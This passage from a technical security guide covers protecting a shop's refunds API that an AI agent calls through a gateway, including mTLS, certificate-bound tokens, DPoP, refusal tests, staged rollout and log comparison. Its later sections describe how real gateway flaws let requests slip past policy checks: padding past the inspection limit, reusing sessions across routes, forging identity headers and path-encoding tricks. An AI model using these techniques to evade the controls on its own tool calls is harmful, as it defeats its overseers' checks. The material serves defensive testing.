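    clientCertificateRef:
      kind: Secret
      name: agent-gateway-cert
    caCertificateRefs:
    - group: ""
      kind: ConfigMap
      name: shop-ca
```

The first reference selects the certificate that the gateway presents, and the second selects the authority that must have signed the API's certificate. The gateway should also check the API's name, because the parcel service may have a certificate from the same authority. Envoy Gateway now requires the API's certificate to list the name that the gateway sends during the handshake if the settings give no server name.

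Envoy Gateway can also use one client certificate for all services. A certificate set for a single service, as above, overrides the general one.

### Close the other network paths

A network rule can keep other machines from even starting a handshake. In Kubernetes, it might look like this, with invented labels:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: refunds-only-from-gateway
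  namespace: refunds
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: refunds-api
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: agent-gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

The rule admits the gateway's containers on port 443 and blocks other containers, so the nightly job needs its own entry. Kubernetes relies on separate network software to enforce the rule. If that software doesn't support such rules, Kubernetes stores the rule without an error, but nothing enforces it.

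A rule based on network addresses also admits any other program that shares the gateway's outgoing address. Microsoft therefore advises services not to treat network location as proof of who is calling.

Network rules are still useful because the machines they block can't exploit bugs in the software that checks certificates. API7 (2026), which sells a gateway based on Apache APISIX, passed on a fix for one such bug in November. For some non-web connections, NGINX could check a client's certificate against the wrong server's settings.

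Cloud providers may create additional addresses automatically. AWS's *How to turn on mutual TLS authentication for your HTTP APIs* warns that, by default, clients can also call an API through an address that Amazon's gateway generates. If the company published the refunds API through that gateway, it would have to close the generated address too.

### Renew certificates automatically

With a 30-day certificate, the shop could renew on day 20, which leaves ten days to repair a failed renewal. The three products handle renewal differently:

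| Gateway | Where the certificate comes from | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon API Gateway | AWS's certificate manager | The gateway picks up a renewed certificate without a new deployment; the company must import a new one itself if its own authority issued it |
| Microsoft API Management | An uploaded file or Key Vault | Automatic with Key Vault; by hand with an uploaded file |
| Envoy Gateway | A Kubernetes secret | A separate tool, such as cert-manager, has to replace the certificate in the secret |

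While Amazon's gateway is renewing its certificate, the service may briefly receive either the old or the new one. Checking the certificate's name works for both, but a service that accepts only one thumbprint would reject some requests.

Amazon API Gateway can still generate its own certificate, which lasts 365 days and has to be renewed by hand. AWS's *Generate and configure an SSL certificate for backend authentication in API Gateway* describes how to do this without an outage. The company running the service adds the new certificate to the service, switches the gateway over, and only then removes the old one.

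The authority's own certificate also expires. To replace it, the API and the gateway must trust both the old and the new authority until every certificate comes from the new one. Apache APISIX suggests alerts seven days, three days and one day before any certificate expires.

### Faults that normal traffic doesn't reveal

Refunds go through normally with any of these four faults, so nobody complains.

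If the refunds API trusts the company's general certificate authority without checking the name on each certificate, every machine with a certificate from that authority can connect, which could mean forty services and the test machine. A name check is weak if the API trusts many authorities, because an attacker needs only one of them to issue a certificate in the gateway's name.

A verification setting may also have no effect. API7's `tls_verify` is supposed to make the gateway check an upstream service's certificate, but an older version of API7's *Upstream mTLS* warned that it did nothing unless the administrator had also selected a client certificate or a certificate authority. Without either, the administration interface still saved the setting and reported success, but the gateway accepted any certificate. The gateway also verified nothing if the administrator selected an authority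 but left out `tls_verify`, even though the authority appeared in the settings.

Since version 3.10.9, from 29 October 2026, `tls_verify` works by itself, but services saved in the faulty form before the upgrade stay unverified until an administrator saves each one again. The current version of API7's *Upstream mTLS* says that if no authority is selected, the gateway uses its general list of trusted authorities, which is normally the operating system's. The gateway would then refuse a certificate from the shop's private authority until an administrator added that authority to the list.

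A gateway may also verify certificates for only some kinds of traffic. In a bug report on Apache APISIX, deekshith-hadil describes turning on verification for plain TCP connections and giving the gateway the wrong certificate authority, and says the gateway still connected.

The third fault arises when a load balancer in front of the API ends the TLS connection. The API then doesn't receive the gateway's certificate directly, so the load balancer copies it into a header. Campbell and Bishop (2023), in *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field*, describe a common form for this header, based on existing practice. They require the load balancer to delete any copy of the header that arrives from outside, and the API to accept the header only from that load balancer. They warn that without these protections the system still works as expected, but attackers can forge the header.

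Version 3.10.10 of API7's gateway, released in November 2026, fixed three flaws that let a client forge an identity header in this way. Each appeared only in a particular situation, so developers who test only normal operation would miss them. For example, when the gateway couldn't reach the service that checks permissions and an administrator had allowed requests to continue anyway, the gateway passed on whatever identity the client had written.

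The shop can avoid the header by using a load balancer that passes the encrypted connection through without decrypting it, as in AWS's example. If the load balancer has to decrypt the connection, the link from the load balancer to the API needs its own protection, or the API is vulnerable to an attack like ALBeast.

The fourth fault is exempting health checks. Monitoring systems often have no certificate, so a team may exempt a path such as `/health`. But the API requests a certificate during the handshake, before the client sends the path. It therefore has to let every client connect without a certificate and enforce the requirement afterwards, for each path.

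That can go wrong when the exemption check and the router interpret an address differently. In one configuration of API7's gateway, the exemption check decoded the `%2F` in `/public%2Fstatus` to a slash, so the request matched the exempt address `/public/status`. The router left the `%2F` encoded and could send the request to a different function without a certificate. API7 fixed this in version 3.10.10 too. The refunds API should answer health checks on a separate port used only for them, and require a certificate for everything on port 443.

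### Faults that stop refunds

When a certificate expires, open connections keep working but new ones fail, because each side checks certificates only during the handshake. If the gateway keeps several connections open, refunds fail more and more often as these close, or all at once when somebody restarts the gateway.

The error depends partly on the software. When the gateway sends no certificate, some versions of NGINX end the handshake, and the gateway reports a 502 ("Bad Gateway"). Others complete the handshake and then return a 400, as in AWS's example.

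| What operators see | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 502 on every request after somebody turns on mTLS | The API rejects the gateway's certificate, or the gateway doesn't trust the API's |
| 502, with a name mismatch in the log | The API's certificate doesn't list the name that the gateway uses |
| 400, "No required SSL certificate was sent" | The gateway has no client certificate in its settings for this service |
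| 403 from the NGINX configuration above | The certificate is valid, but its name isn't on the list |
| More and more 502s, or a sudden stop after a restart | A certificate has expired |
| Failed handshakes after a gateway upgrade, with the same certificates | An old network device can't handle the larger first message that newer, quantum-resistant key exchange needs |

During an outage, somebody may set verification to "off" or "optional" to get refunds working again. As with the audience check, nothing then reminds anyone to turn it back on.

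### Bind the token to the gateway's certificate

An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) defines a token that works only over a connection made with a particular certificate.

When the gateway requests the refund token, it connects to the authorisation server with mTLS. The authorisation server calculates the SHA-256 hash of the gateway's certificate and adds it to the token:

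```
"client_id": "agent-gateway",
"aud": "refunds-api",
"cnf": { "x5t#S256": "Qm3vK8..." }
```

The refunds API then adds a check to the nine it already makes:

```
verify_binding(connection, claims):
  cert  = client certificate of this connection    else 401
  bound = claims.cnf["x5t#S256"]                   else 401
  bound equals base64url(SHA-256(cert))            else 401
```

The hash covers the certificate in its binary form. If the API uses introspection, it finds the same value in the authorisation server's response.

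The second line has to refuse tokens without a `cnf` claim. If a client asks for a bound token over an ordinary TLS connection, Campbell and colleagues let the authorisation server issue an unbound one. An API that compared hashes only when it found the claim would accept that token from anyone who presented it. Thales' *Mutual TLS (mTLS) Client Authentication* also stresses that the login system only adds the claim and the API has to compare the hashes.

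If the agent's token is bound to the agent's certificate, the gateway can't simply forward it. The API would compare the hash with the gateway's certificate and refuse. The gateway therefore needs a token bound to its own certificate, which it can get in the token exchange:

| Connection | Client certificate | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to gateway | Agent's | Bound to the agent's certificate |
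| Gateway to authorisation server | Gateway's | The gateway trades the agent's token for one bound to its own certificate |
| Gateway to refunds API | Gateway's | Bound to the gateway's certificate |

The gateway must use the same certificate on the last two connections. This is easy to get wrong in Envoy Gateway if the gateway uses a separate client certificate for the refunds API and the general one for other connections. The refunds team should also confirm that its authorisation server accepts a bound token in an exchange, since the gateway doesn't hold the agent's private key.

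Renewing the gateway's certificate makes tokens bound to the old one unusable, because the new certificate has a different hash. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the client respond as it would to an expired token, by getting a new one and trying again. If the gateway stores exchanged tokens for ten minutes, it should discard them when its certificate changes. Copies of the gateway with different certificates can't share stored tokens.

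Binding a token to the gateway's certificate adds little if the gateway is the only permitted caller, because a thief with a stolen token can't connect to the API anyway. It helps more when the API accepts several callers. Suppose an intruder takes over the server that runs the nightly job and also finds one of Ana's refund tokens in a log. The intruder can connect with the job's certificate, and the API would then accept an unbound token. It would reject a bound one, because the certificate hash in the token doesn't match the job's certificate. If the authorisation server can't bind tokens, the API can get similar protection more simply by requiring that the token's `client_id` belongs to the caller named in the certificate.

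Binding doesn't help against an intruder in the gateway, who can use both the tokens and the private key.

### DPoP, an alternative without certificates

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, moves the proof from the connection into the request. The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the client sends a short signed statement called a proof.

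WorkOS, which sells login software, lists what the service checks:

- The signature on the proof is valid.
- The proof names the method and web address of this request.
- The proof contains a hash of this access token.
- The key that signed the proof matches the hash in the token.

| | Certificate-bound token | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| What the client needs | A certificate and its private key | A key pair |
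| How often it proves possession | Once per connection | With every request |
| If a load balancer ends the TLS connection | The load balancer has to pass the certificate on safely | The proof arrives unchanged in its header |
| What a thief can do with copied data | Nothing without the private key | Repeat the request to the same address, unless the API rejects old and repeated proofs |

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so TLS has to prevent anyone from changing it on the way. Otherwise, if the order and the amount are in the body, somebody who intercepted the request could change €140 to €200 and the proof would still be valid.

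The gateway can't forward a DPoP proof either, because the agent's proof contains the gateway's address. The gateway would need to exchange the agent's token for one bound to its own key and create a new proof for each request. Since the shop already has certificates on both sides, it should use certificate-bound tokens. DPoP is the better choice if a load balancer that the refunds team doesn't control terminates the TLS connection.

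### What mutual TLS costs in time

Mutual TLS needs no more network round trips than ordinary TLS, because the gateway can send its request straight after its certificate without waiting for a reply. The gateway does have to produce one extra signature, and the API has to check that signature and the certificate. The time this takes depends on the algorithms, the number of certificates in the chain and any revocation check, so the refunds team should measure it on its own network.

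Reusing connections spreads the handshake time over many requests. Suppose a full handshake takes 5 ms, and the gateway sends 200 refund requests an hour at random moments over one connection. The average gap between requests is 18 seconds. If the API closes a connection after it has been idle for *t* seconds, the share of refund requests that need a new handshake is e^(−*t*/18).

| Idle time before the API closes the connection | Refunds that need a new handshake | Average handshake time per refund |
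|---|---|---|
| It closes after every request | 100% | 5 ms |
| 10 seconds | 57% | 2.9 ms |
| 75 seconds | 1.6% | 0.08 ms |

Even 5 ms is short compared with a complete tool call. Reuse matters more for a service that answers thousands of small requests a second.

A service mesh adds overhead that connection reuse doesn't remove, because the proxies at both ends process every request. The team can measure the overhead by sending the same traffic with and without the proxies.

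An open connection can keep working after a certificate expires or is revoked, so the API should close every connection within an hour, even a busy one. Session resumption can also let a client keep connecting after that point, because a returning client skips the certificates and uses a secret from an earlier connection. Rescorla limits each secret to seven days but notes that a server could keep issuing new ones indefinitely, and recommends limiting the total time as well.

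TLS 1.3 can save still more time by letting a returning client send its first request before the handshake is complete. An attacker who records such a request may be able to resend it on another connection. The refunds API should turn this option off, because the few milliseconds it saves aren't worth the risk of a repeated refund request.

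## Test that the service refuses what it should

A successful refund is little evidence that the refunds API checks permissions, because an API with no checks would also pay it. Before signing off the API, a reviewer needs evidence that it rejects bad requests and that the right check rejects each one.

Published guidance covers parts of this testing. Y-Security's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026) reproduces a test from OWASP's guide to testing web applications, in which the tester creates an order with one account and tries to access it with another. A 200 ("OK") response means the API has failed. STIGAView's *Security Requirements Guide* reproduces the US Defense Department's security guide for APIs, which lists what auditors should inspect and what counts as a "finding". OWASP's list of ten risks for MCP, still in beta, includes weak authorisation, missing logs and unapproved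 servers. It doesn't include test procedures, so the shop has to write most of its own tests.

### Prepare the test environment

The test environment needs its own gateway, refunds API, authorisation server and certificate authority, and a payment company account in test mode. The tester also needs the test gateway's private key to send requests that a working gateway would never send. The production gateway's key must never be in the test environment.

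The tester should first send a valid request for €140 on order 8812, which the API should pay. The tester then restores the order and changes one thing at a time. Without that first success, every refusal in the table below could be the result of a mistyped address.

The response code alone doesn't show which check refused the request. NGINX returns a 403 for a certificate that isn't on its list, and the API also returns a 403 for an order in the wrong region, so the tester has to find the refusal and its reason in a log. Google Cloud's *Configure authorization policy advanced features* describes a traffic log that separates refusals by the access policy from refusals by the application behind it. The tester should also look at the order's record and the payment company's account after each test, because a faulty API could return an error after it has paid.

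### The refusal tests

| Test | Expected result | What refuses | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid token, no client certificate | Failed handshake or 400 | NGINX, certificate check | Any program that the network admits can reach the API's code |
| The gateway's certificate, no token | 401 | API, token check | The certificate is enough, so the API pays whatever the gateway admits by mistake |
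| Ana's valid token, from the test machine with its own company certificate | 403 | NGINX, list of names | Any machine with a company certificate can use a stolen token |
| Ana's valid token, with the nightly job's certificate | 401 | API, token binding | An intruder on the job's server can use a stolen token |
| A token for the parcel service, with the gateway's certificate | 401, with "wrong audience" in the log | API, audience check | Tokens for other services work here |
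| Ana's refund token after the company has revoked it | 401 | API, introspection | A revoked token works until it expires |
| €90 on order 9127, which is in South | 403, or 404 if the database hides the order | API, order check | An agent can refund any order whose number it knows |
| €320 on order 8950 without Ana's approval, with the gateway's policy off | 403 | API, agent's limit | The API depends on the gateway for the limit |

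If the network rule works, the test machine can't connect at all, so the request doesn't test the certificate check. The tester should then open the rule in the test environment and repeat the request.

A 403 also counts as a failure in the audience test, because it means the token passed the audience check and the API refused it only for lacking the scope `refunds:create`. The token must also carry the gateway's certificate hash, or the binding check could refuse it and hide a missing audience check. Under the Defense Department's instructions for this check, in STIGAView's *The API must audience-restrict access tokens*, the auditor inspects tokens, reviews the validation code and interviews the developers. An auditor should also run the live test, since code that looks right may not run on every route.

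After revoking the refund token, the tester should wait for as long as the API stores introspection responses, which is 30 seconds in the shop's case, before expecting a refusal. The tester should then repeat the test, revoking the agent's original token instead.

The test with order 9127 has to cover every function that takes an order number. Y-Security lists reading, creating, changing and deleting, as well as requests that return many records at once. An API may check the region when it pays a refund but not when it lists refunds.

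These tests should run automatically before each release, because a later change can undo any of the checks. MCP Inspector, the protocol's own test tool, can automatically repeat test cases for an MCP server, but according to the security company Aembit, it doesn't itself validate audience restrictions or the ban on token passthrough. Google Cloud offers a ready-made test for applications behind its access proxy. Adding the parameter `secure_token_test` to the URL makes the proxy send the application an invalid token.

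### Why the gateway's policy has to be off

In normal operation, the gateway refuses the €320 refund before it reaches the API, so a tester would see the same refusal even if the API had no limit. With the gateway's policy turned off, the request gets through, and any refusal must come from the API.

Order 8950 suits this test because a €320 refund on it breaks only one rule, the agent's €200 limit. A refusal therefore shows that the API reads the agent's name from the token and applies the lower limit.

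The tester should turn off the gateway's permission rules but leave the token exchange running. By default, agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agent traffic, removes the caller's token after validating it. Without the exchange to replace that token, the API would return a 401 for the missing token without checking the limit.

Another test is to turn off the gateway's login check. Agentgateway has a permissive mode that never rejects a request for lacking a valid token. Its general token check defaults to an optional mode, which admits requests without a token, but its separate setting for MCP logins is strict by default. A stranger's request should then reach the API without a refund token and get a 401. If the API issues the refund, the gateway has probably attached its own credential, as in the LiteLLM case.

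The API may refuse the €320 refund even if its check isn't independent of the gateway's. If both layers read the agent's limit from the same policy store, turning off the gateway's rules doesn't change that limit, so the API still enforces it. The tester should also raise the limit to €2,000 in the store that the gateway uses. The API will still refuse the refund if it keeps its own record of the limit, but will pay it if it shares the store. Neither test would reveal a bug in a token library that both layers use, and passing both doesn't protect against a stolen signing key.

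IBM applies a similar principle within its ContextForge gateway. An administrator can let callers in without a login, but the service layer still restricts them to public tools. The login check and the service layer are both part of the gateway, so an intruder who took over the gateway would control both.

### What happened at agentgateway

A gateway can fail to enforce its policy even when nobody has switched it off. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three flaws in which the gateway checked one thing and the upstream service received another. Guan leads security at Wyze Labs and found at least the second flaw himself, and the foundation that hosts agentgateway published his account. Readers can check it against the public fixes and advisories.

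**Translation.** agentgateway can turn an MCP tool call into an ordinary web request. Before version 0.12.0, a tool argument could go beyond its own field and change the request's path, query or headers. In the shop, the gateway might approve a refund on order 8812 while the API received a different order number. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) dates agentgateway's advisory to 5 March. A researcher had already found the same weakness in four gateways, including LiteLLM, that were written in different programming languages.

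Gateways often inspect only the first part of a long request to save memory. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway passed that part to its policy without indicating that it was incomplete, then forwarded the whole request. Guan wrote a rule to block a forbidden value, then got past it by putting a large block of padding before the value.

Since agentgateway 1.4.0, a rule that needs the whole request fails to evaluate if the request is too long. But a "deny" rule that fails to evaluate doesn't block the request. The documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules if a request must be blocked when the rule can't evaluate it.

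**Sessions.** Under the older version of MCP, a client could continue a session over several requests. Guan set up one route to a sensitive server with a policy that refused everything, and another to a harmless server with a policy that allowed everything. He opened a session on the first route and reused it on the second. agentgateway applied the permissive policy and sent the call to the sensitive server. The project rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10, and version 1.4.0 compares the session's server with the current route before continuing the session. The problem remains only for clients of the older version. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* records a related flaw in another gateway, which let a caller resume someone else's session.

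The refunds team can turn these flaws into three more tests:

- Send an order number that contains a slash or a question mark. The API should reject it as malformed.
- Send a €320 refund in a request longer than the gateway's reading limit. If the gateway forwards it, the API should refuse it.
- Open a session on one route and use it on another. The gateway should reject it, and if it doesn't, the API should still refuse a caller without a valid refund token.

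The team should run all of these tests again after an upgrade. In version 1.5, agentgateway also changed its token check, and it now rejects a token that omits the audience when its settings name one. A token with no audience is therefore a useful extra test case for the refunds API.

### Introduce the checks in stages

A new check will also refuse legitimate callers that nobody has prepared. The shop can find them first:

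1. **Log what the API would refuse.** The API runs the new checks on every request but carries the request out anyway. For each failure, it logs the check, the caller's certificate name or address, the function and a request identifier, but never the token. This stage should last at least a month, because some jobs run only at the end of one.
2. **Repair the legitimate callers.** Each caller in the log needs an owner who confirms what it does. Adding every caller to the permitted list would admit an intruder along with the rest.
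3. **Enforce on one route.** Looking up a refund's status is a good start, since a wrong refusal there delays an answer but stops no payment.
4. **Enforce on all routes.** The team runs the refusal tests on each route as it switches over.

Istio, a widely used service mesh, has features for the first stage. Istio's *Dry Run* describes an experimental marker that lets operators see how an access policy would affect real traffic without enforcing it. In *Mutual TLS Migration*, services begin in a permissive mode that accepts both unencrypted connections and mutual TLS. Operators use a dashboard to see which programs still connect without encryption, then switch to strict mode.

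The new checks give no protection while they only write to a log, so each stage needs an end date. A team that waits for a log with no failures may wait forever, because one abandoned program can keep failing the checks.

### Exemptions that end by themselves

Some callers can't meet every requirement on the day enforcement starts. If an exemption is a line in the code that skips the check, it stays until somebody remembers to remove it. The shop can keep exemptions in a list with an end date instead:

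```
- caller:  "CN=cancelled-orders.shop.example"
  skips:   token check (still uses the old key)
  allows:  refunds on cancelled orders
  owner:   orders team
  expires: 2027-01-31
```

The API checks the entry's date on every request, so the job stops working on that day unless its owner has fixed it or obtained a new approval. The API should not start if any entry lacks a date.

**Health checks** need no exemption from permission checks once they have their own port. A test should send a refund request to that port and confirm that the API has no function there to handle it.

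Batch jobs may keep an old key for a while, but the API should restrict it to one function and one machine. The Defense Department's guide treats a key without restrictions on addresses, functions and environment as a finding, and calls for alerts on unusual use.

**Emergency access** is the hardest to design, because people need it when other systems have failed. A switch that turned off the checks during an outage of the authorisation server would let in every caller, including an attacker. The shop could instead give two managers a personal certificate on a hardware key, which works like this:

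1. One manager asks for access, and the other approves it on a system that doesn't depend on the authorisation server.
2. The API admits the first manager's certificate for one hour, without a token.
3. The API still checks the order's remaining balance, and caps emergency refunds at €2,000 in total.
4. Each use sets off an alarm, and somebody else reviews every refund the next working day.

The Defense Department's guide similarly allows a service to rely on stored policy data only while the access server is unavailable, and it requires the data to expire. The shop should practise the procedure twice a year to check that access works, and send a request after 61 minutes to check that access has ended.

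### Find bypasses by comparing logs

The tests show what the API refuses in the test environment. To find out whether requests bypass the gateway in production, the team can compare two logs. The gateway gives each request it forwards a new random identifier, replacing any that the agent sent, and both the gateway and the API record it. This query lists the requests that the API accepted and the gateway has no record of forwarding:

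```
SELECT a.request_id, a.time, a.caller, a.path
FROM   api_accepted a
LEFT JOIN gateway_forwarded g
       ON g.request_id = a.request_id
WHERE  g.request_id IS NULL;
```

On a hypothetical day during the logging stage, the API accepts 1,000,000 requests, most of them lookups. It still answers health checks on its main port.

| Requests in one day | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted by the API | 1,000,000 |
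| Forwarded by the gateway, with a match in the API's log | 999,640 |
| Without a match | 360 |
| – health checks | 310 |
| – a forgotten batch job with an old key | 50 |

The job accounts for 0.005% of the traffic, so a chart of daily volume would not reveal it, but the comparison finds it in one query. The team can then trace the key to its owner and retire it. Once health checks have moved to their own port, the only unmatched requests should come from known direct callers, such as the nightly job. The team should recognise these callers by the name in their certificate.

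The team has to compare individual requests, because totals can mislead. If the API had refused 40 of the forwarded requests, it would have accepted 400 requests from elsewhere, but subtracting the totals would still give 360. A program could also copy an old identifier from a log, so each identifier should count only once and only within a few minutes, and the order and amount should match in both logs. Comparing the order and amount would also expose a translation flaw like agentgateway's.

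The method fails when an attacker controls the gateway. The attacker's refunds pass through it and leave matching entries in both logs, so the list stays empty. An attacker can also use a stolen key from another machine and add false entries to the gateway's log.

Even if the gateway's log is accurate, a matching entry doesn't prove that the gateway was right to forward the request. The flawed version of LiteLLM forwarded requests after their login had failed, and a log that recorded only the forwarding would still contain matching entries. The gateway should therefore also log the result of each check and the version of the policy. Corgea advises LiteLLM's users to look for a login that should have failed, followed by a successful tool call.

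To detect a compromised gateway, the team needs records that the gateway can't change. The authorisation server logs each token exchange, so a refund whose token has no matching exchange points to a forged token. If an intruder exchanged genuine tokens, the refund would have a matching exchange, but the agent application's log would contain no `create_refund` call for it. A payment that appears on the payment company's statement but not in the API's log means that some program paid without calling the API.

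Many MCP systems don't keep good enough logs for this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that the protocol leaves audit logging to the people who build each system, and that many of them log little or nothing. The agency recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also recommends regularly scanning networks for unapproved MCP servers, whose traffic wouldn't appear in either of the shop's logs.

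### Evidence to ask for in an audit

The auditor should pick some of the samples, because a team can prepare one perfect request. In the Defense Department's guide, the auditor runs both permitted and refused requests, then looks for them in the gateway's log and the API's log. To test log matching, the auditor can ask the team to send one harmless lookup straight to the API, then check whether it appears in the next day's list.

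| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the refusal tests, with the software version, the log lines and the good request that succeeded | That version refused these requests for the right reasons | Whether production runs the same version and settings |
| Settings exported from the running production service | The checks are on, with the right audience and list of callers | Whether the software obeys its settings |
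| The €320 test with the gateway's policy off, and again with the limit raised in the gateway's store | The API applies the agent's limit from its own records | Faults in shared libraries and theft of the signing key |
| A measured time from revocation to the first refusal | How long a revoked token can still cause a payment | Tokens that nobody has thought to revoke |
| The list of exemptions, compared with the running settings | Who may skip a check, and until when | Routes that don't pass through the API |
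| A month of log comparisons, with an explanation for each request without a match | The team looks for bypasses and follows them up | Requests from a compromised gateway |
| The auditor's own direct lookup in the next day's list | The comparison detects a real bypass | A bypass with a copied identifier |
| The record of the last emergency drill | Emergency access works, sets off the alarm and ends on time | Whether people would use it only in an emergency |
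| The names of everyone who can change the rules in each layer | Whether one account could switch off both checks | What two people could do together |
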